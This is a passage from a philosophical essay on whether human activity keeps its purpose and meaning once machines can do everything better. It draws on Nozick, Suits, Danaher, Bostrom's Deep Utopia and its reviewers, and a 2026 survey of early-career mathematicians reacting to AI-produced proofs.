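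Another worry is that success in a game is not real. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a useful way to test this worry. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought we would have reason to refuse, because we want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person, and because the machine would confine us to a man-made reality.

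Chess meets the first two of these concerns. The player works out the moves herself, gets better at the game, and usually faces a real opponent, even online. A virtual life of scripted victories and simulated friends would not meet them. Nozick also described a "result machine", which would produce any result in the world that a person's own efforts could have produced. *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) compares Suits's automated utopia to this machine. The players' achievements would be real, but nothing outside the game would depend on them.

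Withdrawing might also seem selfish. Danaher opens his paper with the hikikomori, roughly half a million young Japanese who have shut themselves away at home, but he does not recommend their isolation. He expects people without jobs to have more time for family and friends, and thinks stopping work is selfish only if others must work to support you. In *A post-work world would be a solipsistic nightmare*, Rousse argues that work connects us to the world by making us answerable to others. A team sport can provide some of that accountability, since a player who doesn't turn up lets the others down.

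Care is a more serious difficulty. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that robots may change nappies but cannot love a child or sympathise with an old person, so people would still have to provide this care. They say that much of it now falls to women, and warn that automation alone would not change expectations about who provides it. Anyone who withdrew into games without doing their fair share of it would leave it to others.

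Even without money at stake, people might play games for fame or rank, like the courtiers at Versailles, and that pressure could also spoil the games. Danaher replies that removing economic pressure would be an improvement even if rivalry remained. He also expects rivalry to weaken, because people now seek status partly for the security it brings. He points to the many amateurs who play every week because they love the game.

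Yorke objects instead that nobody can tell whether Suits's utopia would be good. It requires a culture in which people no longer do things for practical ends, and Yorke thinks we cannot imagine such a culture from within our own, or say what its games would be like. Suits's utopians cannot harm one another, which seems to rule out boxing, and they have endless time to study, so even chess might become boring. Yorke therefore keeps the utopia only as an ideal to guide the design of better games.

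Danaher thinks this requirement is too strict. Medicine might heal a boxer's injuries, and people could invent new games as they tired of old ones. Practical needs could also shrink without vanishing, and the lives of the very rich give us some idea of what that would be like. But he concedes that people may always turn new wants into needs, and that status could become the main need even in a utopia of games. That concession makes the utopia easier to imagine, but it undermines his hope that rivalry would fade once people no longer had to earn a living.

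## What would be worth doing if machines did everything better?

Danaher's life of games requires only that people no longer have to earn a living. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a larger change in *Deep Utopia*. He supposes that people have built superintelligent AI safely and use it well, so that no practical purpose requires human effort any more. He calls this the post-instrumental condition. The book consists mostly of fictional lectures. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, notes that Bostrom tries out ideas and hedges on several key questions instead of defending one thesis. Bostrom answers some of these questions more directly in interviews.

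### Losing more than jobs

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. This is the problem that worried Keynes, and Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could solve it. In a passage Hammerton quotes, Bostrom wants this culture to encourage hobbies, spirituality, sport, conversation and appreciating nature and the arts. He told Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, that society should put enjoyment and appreciation ahead of usefulness and efficiency, which would mean rebuilding the school curriculum. Keynes would probably have agreed, since he admired people who could enjoy things directly.

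Deep redundancy is the loss of any need for effort, in free time as well as at work. Hammerton gives two of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, so nobody would need to exercise. AI could edit new knowledge and skills into the brain, so nobody would need to study.

Adding knowledge by editing the brain directly would be very hard. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom explains that a machine would have to read a vast number of synapses, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging existing knowledge or altering the person's character too much. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could manage this. Until then, reading, thinking and talking remain the best ways to learn, so study would probably remain worthwhile for longer than most jobs.

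Bostrom doubts that even parenting would still be worth doing. In a passage Cuthbertson quotes, he writes that if an AI could raise children better than any human, parents might be slightly harming their child whenever they "indulged in some DIY parenting".

In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview with Spencer Greenberg from The Cognitive Revolution, Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Rent, toothbrushing and other people's needs give human lives their shape, and he asks what would hold those lives together if such needs disappeared.

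### Would any purposes be left?

The worry rests on a short argument:

1. Effort has a purpose only if it secures something that people could not have as well without it.
2. At technological maturity, when people have nearly every technology that is possible, almost nothing is of that kind.
3. People would therefore have almost no purposes left.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that it is probably a mistake to believe a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better. He argues that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and they don't seem to mind. He says he might spend a day trying to cycle faster up a mountain, and it doesn't matter to him that someone else is much better at it.

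Amodei is right that an activity can still be worth doing when a machine does it better, but Bostrom raises a different problem, which is that machines could give us the results we do the activity for. A slow cyclist who trains to get fit still has that reason to ride when others are faster. She would lose it if a machine could make her fit overnight, but she would still have a reason to ride if she also enjoyed the climb.

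Whether the argument works depends on what "something" means in its first line. If it means only results separate from the effort, such as fitness, the first premise is false, because people also ride for the sake of riding. If it includes the ride itself, the second premise is false, because she can't have ridden up the mountain without riding up it. The argument does work where people want a result and don't care how it comes about.

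In *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, a review of Bostrom's book in Arena Magazine, Ginevra Davis reports his finding that many activities people value for themselves also have a large practical component. A father may enjoy reading to his daughter, but he also wants her to learn to read, and he might enjoy it less if he knew she would learn faster from a machine.

Bostrom himself limits the second premise. He told Coda Story that machines could achieve any *practical* objective better than people, and compared the result to a fully automated Disneyland, which would still need children to enjoy it. People cannot delegate enjoyment to machines. In Bi's interview, Bostrom adds that customers may want a human priest, prostitute or politician even if a machine had the same abilities, a view close to Imas's forecast about jobs.

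Some reviewers question whether a shortage of purposes would be so bad. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* calls Bostrom's brief remark that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose a stronger argument than his main ones. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, thinks the whole book reflects the values of present-day Western academics. The book has little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which people in other times have wanted badly. Hanson may be right about the far future, but people who have Bostrom's values now still have reason to ask whether they should want the world Bostrom describes.

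### Pleasure, art and golf

Bostrom's first answer is pleasure. He told Greenberg that people dismiss it too easily and that it might turn out to be the most important thing. Anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine will want more than pleasure. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander reads Bostrom's other answers as meant for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

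The next proposal is to attach the pleasure to something worth contemplating, such as beauty, truth or goodness. People could improve their own minds until they got far more out of a book or a proof than anyone does now. Bostrom isn't sure whether someone who lived long enough would run out of art, but he points out that simpler pleasures can be enjoyed again and again. In a passage Alexander quotes, he suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they had a century earlier. A life of such pleasures would have satisfied Keynes's charwoman, who looked forward to hearing the music in heaven without joining in the singing.

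For people who want to do something, Bostrom proposes artificial purpose, in which they set themselves an arbitrary goal that includes limits on how they may reach it. His example is golf, a game in Suits's sense. Such goals can work even when technology could help. Alexander notes that people can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, and climbers don't feel that this spoils their achievement.

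Alexander doubts, however, that sport would survive perfect knowledge. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in a year's time. The winner would be whoever followed the training programme most closely, and someone might lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Football would be harder to predict, but people who could redesign their bodies would struggle even to define an unfair advantage.

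This is a good objection to sport as a spectacle but a weaker one to sport as a personal challenge. Most people who enter a marathon already know they won't win, and a runner still has to complete the course even if her time has been correctly predicted.

### Climbing Everest for a friend

Bostrom argues that other people's wishes can give us real purposes, even if, as some people will object, the ones we make up for ourselves are not real. Alexander illustrates this with Everest. Suppose Anna pledges to be sad unless Ben climbs the mountain, and alters her own brain so that she will be. Ben cares about Anna, and he can't send a robot or take a helicopter because her happiness depends on his making the climb. He now has a reason to climb that he didn't invent, and he helps her if he reaches the top. Anna also benefits, because she has given a friend a purpose.

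Alexander calls this "a little gimmicky", and Bostrom admitted to Greenberg that the two-person version was "a little bit hokey". One problem is that Anna could cure her sadness with the technology that caused it, so Ben's climb is necessary only because she refuses to use it. Another is that she never cared about the climb. She made the pledge to give Ben something to do, and a need created for that reason is not much better than a goal he set himself.

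Greenberg offered a more convincing case. If a man asks a friend to speak at his wedding and the friend reads out a speech written by an AI, the groom may be disappointed even if the speech is very good. He could have the disappointment removed, but that wouldn't give him what he wanted, which was for his friend to think about him. He would have wanted that however busy his friend was. This suggests that we can tell real purposes from contrived ones by asking whether the other person would still have the wish if nobody were short of things to do, as the groom would and Anna wouldn't.

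Many promises, family ties and traditions pass this test. Alexander mentions a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, and points out that no robot can fast for someone else on Yom Kippur. Bostrom thinks there are many "quiet values" of this kind, including aesthetic ones, which urgent problems now obscure as daylight hides the stars.

Religious rites may be less secure than family ones, such as remembering a grandmother, which don't depend on whether any religion is true. Alexander imagines that people make themselves intelligent enough to work out which religion is true. If none were, prayer would lose its object. If one were, and everyone knew exactly what each act of worship achieved, going to church might feel like an administrative chore.

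Alexander also thinks that Bostrom neglects politics. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without helpful technology, where a climber who fell would die. Alexander asks whether the law should allow a zone in which people couldn't call for rescue if they changed their minds. Citizens could disagree about that no matter how rich they were. But a superintelligence might make such decisions better than voters. In that case, politics would give people a purpose only if they cared about governing themselves as well as about good government.

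### Does meaning require making a difference?

Someone could have plenty of purposes and still think their life didn't amount to much. According to Hammerton, Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life, holds that a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would fail this condition if human effort were entirely redundant. But people there could still be virtuous and could love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities than anyone has today. He asks why that wouldn't be enough. His own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", allows a life to be meaningful without producing anything good.

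Ordinary examples seem to support Metz. A man who admires doctors but walks past someone bleeding in the street doesn't strike us as living meaningfully. But he could have helped, and his failure to do so makes us doubt that he loves the good at all. In Bostrom's utopia, nobody would need his help. A fairer comparison is a bedridden woman who can no longer do anything for her friends but takes great delight in how well they are doing. Her life still seems to have meaning, though many people would say it had more when she could help.

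Metz's condition may also be easier to meet than Bostrom's concession implies. A friend who writes his own wedding speech gives the groom something no machine could. If utopia contained many such acts, people would still produce value, though on a small scale.

Hammerton objects that Bostrom presents a theory on which life in utopia can be meaningful but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Hammerton adds that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh one good against another, though he suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. This gap matters in parenting, for example. Bostrom told Bi that continuing an existing relationship has value, even if a robot could take the parent's place without anybody noticing, so a parent would have to weigh that bond against the small harm of an inferior upbringing.

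Bostrom's defence of utopia doesn't always need a precise account of how much meaning matters relative to other values. In Levy's *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, an interview for *Wired*, he says that meaning is only one of the values he considers, and compares having to spend half of one's waking hours on work one doesn't enjoy to a partial form of slavery. People can prefer utopia to a life of drudgery and disease without weighing these values exactly. They would need more precise weights to choose between deep utopia and a halfway world without disease or compulsory work, where study and exercise were still necessary.

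Agatonović (2025) makes a more basic objection, that Bostrom overlooks how closely human meaning and values are tied to work. If "work" means paid work, contented retirees are evidence against the objection. If it means any effort that achieves something, Bostrom has not overlooked the tie, because it is the problem he set out to solve.

### A test case in mathematics

Mathematicians are among the first people to see machines produce results they had hoped to achieve themselves. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude in about six weeks in November 2026. The conjecture, which concerns the prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and nobody yet understood why it works.

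Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and October. Of those who answered, 69.9 per cent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero 2026) reports from the same survey that 76 per cent expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, and that 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research while 10 per cent felt more motivated. The survey spread by email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Almost everyone replied before OpenAI published more than 700 AI solutions to open problems on 6 October.

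These percentages combine two losses, since a student may lose motivation because she expects no job or because she no longer sees the point of the research. The written answers help to separate the two. Some respondents were worried about money, for example that a university would rather buy $2,000 of AI use than pay a postdoc $40,000 a year. Another was less worried about getting a permanent post than about what they would contribute in it in five or ten years. One had published a couple of papers that essentially wrote up proofs discovered by AI, and described them as "good for my CV, but I am not proud of them".

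How much purpose people lost depended on what they wanted from mathematics. One respondent was relaxed about AI taking over because "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, then saw an AI immediately find a much shorter one, and now felt that working out technical proofs was meaningless. A third was excited to see AI answer their questions but missed the struggle, which had been fun and had led to deep understanding.

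Amodei's point about being outdone doesn't much help young mathematicians. They have always had more brilliant colleagues, but those colleagues left most problems unsolved. Romero reads Amodei as suggesting that people could play games and go for walks, and doubts that this would satisfy people who have built their lives around intellectual work.

Understanding is a more promising purpose, since people still have to gain it for themselves. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians should stop competing with machines to produce theorems and concentrate on understanding, explaining and developing mathematics. This would suit the respondent who just wanted to know. Others were drawn to mathematics by discovery, and one said that digesting machines' proofs for a living would not be very pleasant.

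Job security probably also affects how people answer this question. Matt Baker, an established mathematician, writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that AI is "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage of his career. But he has already proved theorems of his own, much as retirees have already had careers, so his contentment doesn't show that a secure income alone would satisfy someone starting out.

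Mathematicians who miss the struggle of finding proofs could agree to work without AI, much as climbers choose to climb Everest without a helicopter. One respondent would prefer never to use AI and would strictly follow a shared rule limiting it, but feels pressure to use it because competitors use it to work faster. As long as jobs depend on publications, young mathematicians can't easily find out whether solving problems without AI, for its own sake, would satisfy them.
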